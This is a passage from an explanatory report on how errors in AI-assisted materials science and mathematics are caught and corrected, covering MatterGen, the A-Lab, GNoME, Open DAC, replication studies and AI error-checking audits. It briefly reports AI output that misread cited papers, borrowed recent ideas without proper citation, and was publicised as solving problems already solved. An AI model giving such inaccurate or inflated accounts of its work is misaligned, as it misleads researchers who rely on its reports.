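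He suggests that the software failed to match two descriptions of the same crystal. Its rule for comparing compositions is a simpler explanation. The software compared two ordered crystals only if they had the same elements in the same ratio, and it compared a prediction with a disordered crystal only if the proportion of each element agreed within about 10 per cent. The proportion of tantalum in TaCr₂O₆ is a third lower than in TaCrO₄, so the software apparently never compared them. The team had chosen this definition deliberately, and Zeni and colleagues warned that some structures they counted as different could be alloys of the same elements in different proportions.

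The A-Lab's mistake recurred in a narrower form. The A-Lab team had no systematic check for known disordered relatives of its targets. Microsoft's team had one, but it allowed a new mixture of a known material's elements to count as a new material. A chemist who searched the ICSD for oxides of tantalum and chromium would have found the 1972 structure.

The fourth referee, who reviewed the synthesis, came close to identifying the problem. The referee pointed out that if chromium had its usual charge of 3+, tantalum in TaCr₂O₆ would need a charge of 6+, which is not stable. The team measured the charges and reported tantalum at 5+ and a mixture of chromium at 3+ and 4+. The referee replied that chromium at 4+ is uncommon but did not pursue the objection. The usual charges do balance in TaCrO₄, where tantalum at 5+ and chromium at 3+ offset four oxygen atoms at 2− each. None of the referees'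 reports mentions that compound.

The same referee did catch another known compound, Cr₂MoO₆, which was one of the three failed targets. Chemists had made it at high pressure in 1978, but the matcher classed it as novel because the 1978 structure was not in the ICSD. The team added a citation. In this case a specialist's knowledge made up for a gap in the database, but a paper's referees may not include someone who knows the relevant compounds.

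### A slower critique of a smaller claim

| Date | Days since publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | 0 | Nature publishes the MatterGen paper online |
| 24 March 2025 | 67 | Juelsholt has opened Microsoft's refinement files |
| 21 November 2025 | 309 | He presents the finding at a seminar |
| 5 January 2026 | 354 | The second version of his preprint appears |
| 20 April 2026 | 459 | Materials Horizons publishes the critique |

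Juelsholt's critique covered one compound and took more than four times as long as the critique of the A-Lab, which covered 43 compounds and took 99 days. Most of that time passed between his first look at the files and the seminar. The journal was not the main cause of the delay, since Materials Horizons published the article 67 days after he submitted it on 12 February 2026. The later preprint, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026), still carried a notice that it had not been peer reviewed.

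Juelsholt had easy access to the data because Microsoft had posted the measured pattern and the details of its fit. He did not have to trace curves from a plot, as the A-Lab's critics had, and he praised the team's openness. But he worked alone, and there seems to have been no public argument in the first week that might have brought him collaborators. The delay supports the pessimistic reading.

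Juelsholt did not contact the Microsoft team before publishing, and the team does not appear to have published a reply. The dispute has therefore had peer review from critics, but no one has judged between the two sides.

### Carbon capture and the Open DAC dataset

Another dispute concerns materials that might remove carbon dioxide from the air. Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms, and some can trap gases in their pores. In November 2023, the same month as the GNoME and A-Lab papers, Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology, posted a preprint about a dataset of these frameworks. ACS Central Science published the work in 2024 as *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*. The dataset contains more than 38 million quantum-chemical calculations on thousands of frameworks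 holding carbon dioxide, water or both. It is meant to train models that can find good candidates faster.

Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025) replied in the same journal on 29 May 2025, about a year after the article. In a four-page comment, *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”*, they suggest that the structures the article recommended are artifacts of its method. If so, the promising numbers came from how the researchers did the calculations and do not describe how a real material would behave.

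This fault differs from the A-Lab's. Nobody had claimed to make the frameworks, and the objection does not depend on whether chemists already knew them. It is also harder for an outsider to see than a bad fit, because a doubtful number looks like any other until someone examines how the researchers calculated it.

The journal published the criticism under a title that names the original article, so a reader who searches for either will probably find both. This makes the criticism easier to find than that of the A-Lab paper, whose corrected version does not cite its critics. But publishing the criticism does not change the article, and it leaves readers to decide who is right.

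Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025) have since produced a successor, *The Open DAC 2025 Dataset for Sorbent Discovery in Direct Air Capture*, which Meta announced on 4 August 2025. It has nearly 70 million calculations on 15,000 frameworks, and the team says it significantly improves the accuracy of the calculations and the treatment of flexible frameworks. A project of that size must already have been well under way when the criticism appeared, 67 days before the announcement, so the critique probably contributed little to it. A better dataset can still help people who never read the dispute, as long as they stop using the old one.

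### The preprint that MIT disavowed

One later case involves suspected fabrication and should be considered separately from honest mistakes. In late 2024, an economics doctoral student at MIT circulated a preprint claiming that scientists at a large company had discovered 44 per cent more materials with the help of an AI tool. The forum post about a retracted AI productivity paper refers to this preprint. Its claim was about a laboratory's productivity, not any particular crystal.

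In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked two MIT economists who had praised the work, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, how the technology worked and why he had never heard of such a laboratory. The economists took his questions to the university. In May, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and it asked the preprint server to withdraw the manuscript. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders do not know exactly what it found.

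The process took about half a year, much less than the 782 days Nature needed for the A-Lab. One reason may be that a university can demand records from its own student, but Palgrave could not demand them from a laboratory in Berkeley. The accusation was also different, because the MIT case raised doubts about whether the data were real, whereas the A-Lab's critics accepted its measurements as real and questioned their interpretation. Re-analysing the MIT data would not have been enough to resolve those doubts.

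The MIT case shows that an outsider's basic question can uncover a problem that prominent experts in the author's field have missed. It does not show whether materials scientists learned from the A-Lab, because no check for compositional disorder would have caught the problem.

### Changes in tools and habits

The A-Lab's own group has rebuilt the step that failed, the interpretation of X-ray patterns. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), with Gerbrand Ceder as senior author, describes a program that searches for every plausible explanation of a pattern and shows the user all those that fit well. The paper states that several combinations of compounds can often fit one pattern, as the critics had said about the A-Lab's results.

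Dara starts with a list of known crystals that contain the right elements, compares their peaks with the measured ones, and picks out the most promising. It runs a Rietveld refinement for each of these, then tries adding more crystals one at a time. It stops when an addition no longer improves the fit by at least 2 per cent, or when it reaches five crystals. It then returns a ranked list of combinations. If someone thinks they have made a new solid solution, for example, the list should also include the more ordinary possibility that the powder is a mixture of its known ingredients.

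Many crystals have almost the same pattern. Dara puts these in one group and continues the search with whichever has the highest score:

score = 1 ÷ (misfit + total percentage change in the three edges of the repeating unit)

The second term penalises a crystal that fits only after the program has stretched or squeezed it. The A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ sample, for example, had a unit-cell edge of 4.203 Å. Pure magnesium oxide, at 4.214 Å, would have to shrink by 0.26 per cent in each direction to match, which adds 0.78 to the denominator. A known solid solution with the right amount of nickel would need almost no change, so it would score higher if it fitted equally well.

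Dara still reports the other members of each group. If its reference list included both forms of the A-Lab's tin pyrochlore, it would presumably show the ordered prediction next to the disordered compound from the 1980s. It could not distinguish which was in the powder, because Fei and colleagues did not design it to determine which elements occupy which sites. But the known compound would be hard to overlook. Dara cannot report a compound missing from the list, so it does not replace a literature search.

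Some researchers have also become more careful about what they call new. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), Szymanski and Bartel, who also co-wrote the A-Lab paper, compared four generative AI methods with simpler, established ones, such as swapping ions in known compounds. The established methods were better at producing new stable materials, but Szymanski and Bartel immediately add in the abstract that many of these closely resemble known compounds.

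Dairaghi describes two other projects with modest claims. Joseph Montoya's team at the Toyota Research Institute narrowed its AI predictions to six targets and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. A group led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reported two new crystals in 2025. Checking one or two compounds thoroughly is much easier than checking 41 in 17 days. These claims could still be wrong, and nobody seems to have re-analysed them as closely as the A-Lab's.

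Formal rules show less sign of change. The MatterGen referee chose to ask for a disorder check, and no journal appears to require one for publication. Juelsholt thinks Nature's review should have caught the motionless atoms, which anyone could have seen in the list of refined values. Databases also contain errors. In March 2025, Juelsholt found that the Materials Project listed a tantalum-rich rutile, Ta₂CrO₆, as experimentally verified, although crystals with that much tantalum have a distorted structure. A program trained on that entry would learn the mistake, and one that used it to check whether a material was new could repeat it.

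### An error that stopped the experiment

A project by Google and the company Molecule.one in autumn 2026 shows that things can go differently when a mistake makes an experiment fail. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the teams combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's system, Maria. They wanted a reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks in one container. The AI produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days. Maria then set the conditions for 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan before a robotic laboratory carried it out.

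The nitrogen did not come off as expected. After further checks, chemists found that nearly all of the experiments used two incompatible ingredients, which neither they nor the AI had noticed beforehand. One of the AI's proposed experiments had worked without the troublesome ingredient. The chemists and the AI replaced it, changed some other conditions and tried again. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, as did six of seven in a final round. The preprint also disclosed that the AI had misinterpreted some of the scientific papers it cited.

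People had reviewed the plan and missed the conflict, but the failed experiments gave the chemists a reason to look again. The A-Lab counted its misidentified powders as successes, so nobody had the same reason to recheck them. Human experts are probably most valuable where a wrong answer looks like a good result, because nothing else will prompt anyone to check it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Detection | Adjudication | Amendment | Uptake | Prevention |
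|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Outside chemists, within days | Referees accepted 36 compounds; critics' view not recorded | Correction after 782 days | Old claims still circulate | Group built a tool that shows rival explanations |
| GNoME | Outside chemists, 131 days | DeepMind stood by its claims | None to the paper | Later studies estimated disorder | No disorder caveat in the paper |
| MatterGen | One outside chemist, public by day 309 | No reply apparent | None apparent | Too early to judge | Disorder check added, but it missed TaCrO₄ |
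| Open DAC | Three researchers, about a year | Unclear | Criticism printed in the same journal | Unclear | Successor claims better calculations |
| MIT preprint | Outside computer scientist, about two months | University review | University sought withdrawal | Widely reported | Does not test it |
| Molecule.one | Project's own chemists, after failed experiments | Further experiments | Found before publication | AI errors disclosed in the preprint | Later rounds replaced the ingredient |

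These rows can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the table includes only cases in which someone noticed a problem. Detection therefore succeeded in all six. The five disputed publications could be all the bad ones there were or five out of a hundred, and the table would look the same. The cases are also unusually prominent, with Google, Microsoft, Meta, Berkeley or MIT behind them. A flawed paper from a less famous group would attract fewer readers with a reason to check it.

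The method ecologists use to count animals they cannot see could also estimate how many flawed papers remain undetected. Say two teams independently check the same collection of papers. The first finds ten with serious errors, and the second finds eight, including four that the first team also found. The second team has therefore caught 40 per cent of the first team's ten. If it has also caught 40 per cent of all the flawed papers, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so both have missed about six.

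The existing critiques cannot supply such an estimate because their authors chose different targets and learned from one another. Juelsholt cites both Leeman and colleagues and Cheetham and Seshadri, and was looking for the kind of error they had described. Even two independent teams would tend to miss the same well-hidden mistakes, which would make the estimate too low. A random sample of AI materials papers, each re-analysed by people who did not know whether anyone had criticised it, would give a better estimate.

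## How often science corrects itself elsewhere

Most papers never receive a published critique, and most critiques leave the paper unchanged. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 2,066 articles from leading journals. The web pages of 39 articles, or 1.9 per cent, linked to a critique. Those 39 articles had received 58 critiques, two of which led to a correction. The A-Lab paper got far more scrutiny than most papers do, although it may have had more wrong with it.

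### How many papers receive a critique

Hardwicke and colleagues first examined the rules of 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors in each of 22 disciplines. More than a third (123) offered no way to publish a critique. Many of the others limited the length of critiques, typically to 1,000 words, and some set a deadline, typically 12 weeks after the original paper. The Lancet's letters page allowed 250 words and two weeks. The critique of the A-Lab was 29 pages long, and Mikkel Juelsholt submitted his critique of MatterGen more than a year after the paper appeared, so neither would have met the usual limits.

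The team then took ten 2018 articles from almost every journal that accepted critiques and checked in 2021 whether the journal had linked any critiques to them.

| | Sampled papers | A-Lab paper |
|---|---|---|
| Published critique | 39 of 2,066 papers | Yes, in a different journal |
| Time to critique | Median 133 days | 99 days |
| Length of critique | Median about 250 words | 29 pages |
| Critique re-analysed the original data | 2 of 58 | Yes, from digitised plots |
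| Correction followed | 2 of 58 | Yes, after 782 days |
| Authors' response | 41 of 44 replies said the core claims were unchanged | Withdrew the claim of novelty, kept 36 compounds |

The A-Lab's critics were slightly faster than usual and did far more work. Clinical medicine had the highest rate of critique, at 13 per cent of sampled papers, and the sample contained no linked critiques in chemistry or materials science. Nature belongs to the multidisciplinary group, which had five of the 58. A flawed chemistry paper may therefore be more likely to be publicly challenged in Nature than in a chemistry journal.

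These figures leave out much criticism. Hardwicke and colleagues counted a critique only if the article's own web page mentioned it, which excludes criticism on social media and in other journals. The A-Lab paper does not cite the re-analysis in PRX Energy, so their method would probably have counted it as uncriticised. The 1.9 per cent is a better measure of how often journals tell readers about disputes than of how often disputes occur. The study also did not count corrections that follow a private letter to the editor.

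The rate is low partly because checking brings few rewards. According to *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, many journals still favour novelty, and funders seldom pay for replication, which means repeating a study to see if the result holds. Even among 89 prominent clinical studies, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24.

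A study can be cited often without being replicated. *Comparative clinical trials in psychotherapy* followed up trials that had reported large effects. Other publications had cited those trials 1,035 times, and 126 of these publications were clinical trials, but none repeated an original trial closely enough to count as a direct replication.

### The arsenic-life paper

The best-known recent example of slow correction began in December 2010, when Science published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues claiming that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in its DNA. NASA promoted the result heavily. Within days Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, published a detailed criticism on her blog. Science printed eight critical comments and a reply from the authors in 2011. In 2012 it published two studies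 by other groups that had grown the same bacterium. These groups found that it still needed phosphorus, and they could not detect arsenic in its DNA. Science retracted the paper in July 2025, over the authors' objection.

In both the A-Lab and arsenic cases, detection took days and started with a specialist posting online about a heavily publicised paper. Nature corrected the A-Lab paper in a little over two years, while Science took more than 14 to retract the arsenic paper. Some of that difference is due to a change in editorial policy. Science used to reserve retraction mainly for misconduct, which nobody alleged in the arsenic case, but its editors now consider it appropriate when the experiments do not support a paper's key conclusions.

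Two laboratories largely settled the scientific question about arsenic life within 20 months by testing the same organism. By contrast, no laboratory has remade the A-Lab's list of compounds, so the answer to what its robots made still depends partly on which fit to the X-ray data one trusts.

The journal Science also did more to document the dispute before it acted. By the end of 2012, it had published the claim, the objections, the reply and the failed replications. A reader of the A-Lab paper in 2025 had to know to look in PRX Energy to find the objections. Readers of the arsenic-life paper were better informed for most of the years before the final notice, although arsenic life is a much worse failure than the A-Lab when judged by the date of that notice.

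The authors' reactions also differed, which may affect what readers believe. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reported experiments in which belief in a refuted result dropped sharply when its own authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. The arsenic-life authors never made such an acknowledgment. The A-Lab team gave up the word "novel" but attributed the trouble to misinterpretation. That is a much weaker concession than the one in the experiments, and it is hard to say how much of the effect would carry over.

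### Whether researchers stop relying on a refuted result

Citations fall only modestly after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that the failure was associated with an average citation decline of 14 per cent over 14 years, and that the decline grew with time. Some of the remaining citations may mention the failure, since citation counts include both approval and criticism.

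*Pandora's Box* describes a less encouraging study of three large projects that repeated published experiments. The projects obtained significant results for 39 per cent of the psychology studies, 61 per cent of 18 economics studies and 62 per cent of 21 studies from Nature and Science. Papers whose results failed to replicate had more citations than those whose results held up, and the gap did not change after the projects published their findings. This is compatible with a slow decline of 14 per cent, which might take longer to show up, but it does not suggest that researchers dropped the failed results once they learned of the failures.

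*Psychology, replication & beyond* offers the explanation that when studies conflict, believers cite the ones that worked and sceptics cite the ones that did not. It adds that psychologists tend to abandon a theory because they have lost interest in it, and rarely because one result has refuted it. A claim to have made a particular crystal ought to be easier to settle, because chemists can try to make it again, but most crystals on a list of 380,000 will never interest anyone enough to try.

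Checks can also be wrong. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* describes several failed replications in the best-known psychology project that turned out to be invalid because of problems in the new data. The original authors posted responses pointing out the problems, but the project's verdicts did not change. The project had been cited nearly 3,000 times in three years. A fall in a study's citations after a failed replication is therefore not always a sign of progress.

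### What the caught errors cannot show

Like the materials disputes, these studies do not show how many serious errors go uncaught. Suppose that a field publishes 1,000 papers and its critics expose ten with serious errors. Here are two possible worlds:

| | Few errors missed | Many errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers caught | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed papers missed | 1 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 10 ÷ 11 = 91% | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
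| Flawed papers expected in a random 100 | About 1 | 10 |

Only the first row is observable from the disputes themselves. An eleventh case would not help much, because it could be interpreted either as another success for the critics or as a sign of how much remains to be found.

The absence of a critique is just as ambiguous. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, recalls the geochemist Clair Patterson, who estimated in 1953 that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old. Patterson said that some of the world's best critics had tried to refute his estimate, and it held up. A paper with no published refutation may have withstood similar attempts, or no one may have read it carefully.

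A random audit could distinguish between the two worlds. Auditors would pick 100 of the 1,000 papers at random, including dull ones that nobody had questioned, and examine each with the same care. If they found ten with serious errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 5.5 to 17.4 per cent, which implies between 55 and 174 flawed papers in the whole field. The ten known cases would then be between 6 and 18 per cent of the flawed papers, a rough estimate that still rules out a catch rate of 91 per cent.

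The calculation assumes that the auditors are always right. Suppose instead that they check all 1,000 papers, detect 60 per cent of the flawed ones and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the sound ones. If 11 papers were flawed, they would flag about seven of those and 49 sound ones, so most of their flags would be wrong. If 100 were flawed, they would flag 60 of those and 45 sound ones, so most of their flags would be right. An audit therefore needs a second check of the flagged papers and a test of how many flawed papers the auditors miss.

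The replication projects come closest to such an audit, since they aimed to repeat published studies systematically rather than wait for complaints. They are expensive, and a failed replication does not by itself prove the original wrong. AI systems could make audits much cheaper, at least for errors visible in the text, data or code.

### AI systems that look for errors

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a random audit of AI research. The team, based mainly at the company Together AI, drew 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. One copy of GPT-5 checked each paper for objective mistakes, such as faulty formulas or tables that contradict the text, and a second copy removed false alarms. The average number of mistakes found in papers from NeurIPS, one of the conferences, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

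Most of these mistakes are minor. The checker flagged at least one in 99.2 per cent of all the papers, so whether a paper has a mistake is a poor measure of its quality. In 31 per cent of NeurIPS papers, it flagged a mistake that might change a result or mislead a typical reader. One ICLR paper, for instance, described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million.

To measure false alarms, members of the team reviewed 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. To measure misses, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 per cent. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true number of mistakes in a NeurIPS paper of 2025 would be about:

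5.9 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 8

This is only a rough estimate, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The team also chose the 60 papers from those with a potentially substantive flag, and the rate of false alarms may differ in other papers. The evidence for a rise since 2021 is a little stronger, because the rise also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation. But it still depends on the checker being equally accurate on old and new papers.

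The checker was less reliable at identifying which mistakes were important. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, human reviewers rated 86 as substantive and the checker flagged 76, but they agreed on only 62. A journal that acted only on the checker's 76 would have missed 24 that the reviewers rated as substantive.

Serious errors seem harder to find in general. The 2025 benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* contains 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to an erratum or a retraction. No model in the original test found more than about 21 per cent of them. In an earlier experiment, which *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) credits to Liu and Shah, models found seven of 13 planted errors.

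| Test | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah, 2024 | 13 planted technical errors | 54% |
| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, 2025 | 91 real errors that led to errata or retractions | At most about 21% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, 2025 | 90 planted errors of four kinds | 60% |

The tests used different models and papers, so the table does not show a trend, and models from late 2026 may well do better. Planted errors seem easier to find than errors that authors and referees missed, which are the ones that matter for correcting the record.

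Researchers find some errors when a prediction disagrees with a reference work. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, used an AI model to predict boiling points and found that some disagreed with a standard database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong until he read the original literature, which showed that the errors were in the database.

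### AI systems that rerun experiments

A more demanding check is to run a paper's code and see whether it produces the claimed results. SAI Labs, co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried this in July 2026 on all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, less than 1 per cent of submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), only 62 per cent had released code. SAI completed reproductions of 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims in 34 of them, and more than 80 per cent in only eight.

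Qazinform and Inc. Russia report the same counts, 34 and eight, but out of only the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Either way, fewer than one paper in ten passed the higher threshold.

The other nine were not necessarily wrong. The median paper had between 28 and 30 per cent of its claims reproduced, but this rose to between 42 and 50 per cent when SAI left out experiments that had not run, had stopped early or had needed too much hardware. Four papers relied on models that were no longer online, so results that depended on those models could not be checked. Other discrepancies were more telling. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31 per cent, about eight times as many.

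Such checks can also be expensive. Huxiu reports SAI's estimate that a full rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper at Google's public cloud prices. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 papers and approach $2.2 million for one.

A larger and looser exercise took place that same summer. Anyone could choose an ICML paper and have a coding agent try to reproduce it, and an automated judge assessed the results (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). The organisers offered early participants $20 each in computing credit, which would cover only a small part of a full rerun of most of SAI's papers. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent. It rated 266 papers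 (12 per cent) as fully reproduced.

Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11 per cent of the total. The rate must be at least as high among papers that more than one team examined, because only those papers could have conflicting results. Participants chose which papers to examine, so the percentages do not describe ICML as a whole.

An astronomy test shows how a competent rerun can fail to match a sound paper. The Russian news report *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026) describes how researchers analysed one dataset in 12 ways chosen in advance, varying which objects to include and how to correct the distances. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. The original paper had stated the crucial correction, but the AI agents did not identify it as important until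 the analysis showed its effect. Someone who tried only one of the other 11 versions might have reported that the paper did not replicate.

### What these tools would have done for the A-Lab

The A-Lab's main faults fall largely outside what these systems test. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built does not assess novelty, by design, so it would not have tested the claim that did the most damage. Rerunning the A-Lab's refinement software on its own data would presumably have produced the same poor fits and confirmed that the team had reported them accurately. It would not have addressed the chemists' complaint that the calculation could not support the conclusion. A more useful tool would have compared each target with its known disordered relatives, as later programs partly do.

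AI tools may do more to prevent errors than to correct them, because authors can use them before anyone's reputation depends on the result. Qazinform also reports a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, in which 35 per cent said Google's checking tool had identified errors in their manuscripts and 31 per cent said it had prompted further experiments. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how many errors the tool missed.

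When errors in published papers become easier to find, the bottleneck can move to judging them. Pielke argues in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that checking published research has become far easier. This seems more plausible for economics, where the data often fit on a laptop, than for the training of large models or the synthesis of crystals. His example is an audit in which anonymous auditors used AI to help check 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and listed 147 serious problems. The auditors classed 53 as major defects and 94 as "major contested choices", and said that none was severe enough to overturn a core result.

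Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it had appeared six days before Californians voted on a wealth tax. The auditors published their findings but not their code or data, so outsiders could not easily check their work. The auditors themselves described nearly two thirds of the problems as matters on which economists might reasonably differ, so someone still has to hear both sides, even if faster software can find more such problems.

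Few institutions have the job of correcting published papers. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting the papers they publish, and proposes a separate track for refutations and critiques, with its own reviewing standards. This track would give critics somewhere to publish and some credit for their work, but it would not oblige the original authors to respond or the conference to amend the paper.

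## What each reading implies for overseeing AI output

A government, funder or company overseeing AI output could draw opposite lessons from the materials disputes. An optimist about self-correction would require developers to publish their data and trust outside experts to check it, while a pessimist would hire reviewers and make everyone wait for their reviews. Both plans rest on assumptions that go beyond what happened to GNoME and the A-Lab, and writing the arguments out in steps makes those assumptions easier to see.

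### The optimist's argument

1. When a developer releases an AI result with its evidence, outside experts can check it.
2. Some of them will, because they care about their field and gain standing by exposing a false claim.
3. Developers lose standing when a claim collapses, so they correct it and take more care next time.
4. Therefore open release, outside experts and reputational incentives will catch false AI claims.

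The A-Lab dispute supports the idea that outsiders can check a result if they have the evidence. The GNoME dispute supports it only in part, because GNoME included no measurements to check.

Correction worked well in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected right away. On his site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers admitted the mistake and most of the posts disappeared. The A-Lab team had similarly taken a compound's absence from a database as a sign that nobody had made it. But Bloom had a much easier job than the chemists,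 since the claim concerned ten problems on a list he maintained.

It is less clear that developers take more care next time. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. Experts spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper and told Scientific American that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Reputation also seems to be a weak check on claims that are inflated rather than plainly false. DeepMind stood by GNoME when critics called its crystals trivial, and it is hard to see how that hurt the company.

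The optimist can reply that most claims nobody checks are never used. No one will build a battery from a database entry that no chemist has read. This is a good answer for crystals, because making one takes a specialist who will examine the prediction closely first, but a poor one for AI output that goes straight into use, such as code that a company runs without reading.

### The pessimist's argument

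1. A false AI result can look like a success, so no failed experiment will expose it.
2. Volunteers examine a small share of AI results, and they choose which ones.
3. People may rely on a result before any volunteer has examined it.
4. Therefore review must be staffed, funded and finished before anyone relies on a claim.

The A-Lab's misidentified powders show how an error can be mistaken for a success. Researchers may also rely on AI output before anyone has reviewed it. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that the proof had simplified his own work. Nobody had verified it when 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed his comments in late November, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it.

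The premises still don't fully support the conclusion. They show that unreviewed claims are risky, but not that review would remove the risk or be worth the wait. Nature published the A-Lab paper after months of peer review, and readers may look at a paper less carefully when they know it has passed review.

The pessimist can answer that journal referees are usually unpaid and were not asked to refit X-ray patterns, while a reviewer hired to refit all 43 would have had to look at the plots, where the worst faults were visible. That seems right, but it suggests that reviewers' instructions matter at least as much as their pay.

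The pessimist wants claims reviewed before anyone relies on them, and the optimist wants to review only the claims that someone will use. A rule requiring review when someone is about to use a claim could satisfy both. They would still disagree about who should pay for the review and whether anyone would notice when people started using a claim.

### How many experts would it take?

Seven authors wrote the A-Lab critique, which covered 43 compounds and reached PRX Energy 62 days after the original paper. At that rate, checking GNoME's list of 384,870 crystals would take:

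384,870 ÷ 43 ≈ 8,950 efforts of the same size

8,950 × 62 days ≈ 555,000 days, or about 1,520 years for one team

This estimate is rough. The critics surely had other work to do, and they had posted a preprint by day 40, which would lower the total to about 980 years. But Leeman and colleagues had X-ray patterns to work from, while someone would first have to try to make GNoME's crystals. The A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days. At that rate, a single such laboratory running without a break would need about 309 years to attempt the whole list, and chemists would then have to interpret the results.

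The optimist would say that nobody needs to check the whole list. If 1 per cent of the predictions need expert review, the sum becomes much more manageable, and a random sample costs less still:

| | Full list | 1 per cent | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals to check | 384,870 | 3,849 | 300 |
| Efforts like the A-Lab critique | 8,950 | 90 | 7 |
| Time for one team of seven | 1,520 years | 15 years | 14 months |
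| Time for ten teams | 152 years | 18 months | 2 months |
| Person-years | 10,600 | 106 | 8 |
| Cost at $150,000 per person-year | $1.6 billion | $16 million | $1.2 million |

These figures use an assumed salary and exclude the cost of making the crystals. Even so, a research funder or an AI company could pay $16 million, but not $1.6 billion to check one list.

The plan makes sense if people choose the 1 per cent from crystals that someone wants to use. GNoME's 528 promising lithium conductors, for example, would take about 12 efforts. But choosing the most suspicious entries would not clean up the list. If one entry in ten were wrong, the list would contain 38,487 errors, and about 34,600 would remain even if every crystal sent to the experts were one of them.

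A random sample is useful because the work it requires hardly depends on the length of the list. If all 300 crystals in the sample passed, a reader could be fairly confident that no more than 1 per cent of the list was wrong, whether the list had 400,000 entries or 40 million. The sample would not identify the remaining errors, though.

Software can reduce the load further. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that sorted AI-written proofs and flagged 29 as wrong. Two experts checked all 29 and confirmed 26. They also read a random 18 of the 371 proofs in another category to check the judge's classification. That check was sensible but small. Even if it had found no errors, as many as 15 per cent of the 371, about 57 proofs, could have been misclassified.

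Automated checkers are also weak at catching omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were pieces of information left out of a paper. The A-Lab paper's most damaging fault was also an omission, since it did not mention the known disordered relatives of its compounds.

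### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a similar checking problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors, which left part of the checking to readers.

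OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. It revised 14 others, so it had amended 17 of the 722 manuscripts within about a day, while Nature took 782 days to amend the A-Lab paper. OpenAI controls its own repository and didn't need an editor's permission. It records each correction as a new version and keeps the old one public, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

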